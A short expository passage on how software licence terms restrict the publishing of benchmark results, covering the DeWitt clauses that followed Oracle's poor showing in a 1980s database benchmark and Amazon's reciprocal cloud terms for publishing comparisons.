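Licence terms can hinder all of these remedies. In the 1980s, David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin helped publish a database benchmark on which Oracle did poorly. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without permission, and other companies adopted similar terms, now known as DeWitt clauses. These clauses also create a selection effect, since a company is more likely to approve favourable results.

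Amazon's cloud terms are better. They let customers publish comparisons that include everything needed to repeat the test, and in return Amazon may test the customers' products and publish the results. Such terms let the losing company show how its product would have scored with a better setup, though they don't guarantee that the original setup was fair.
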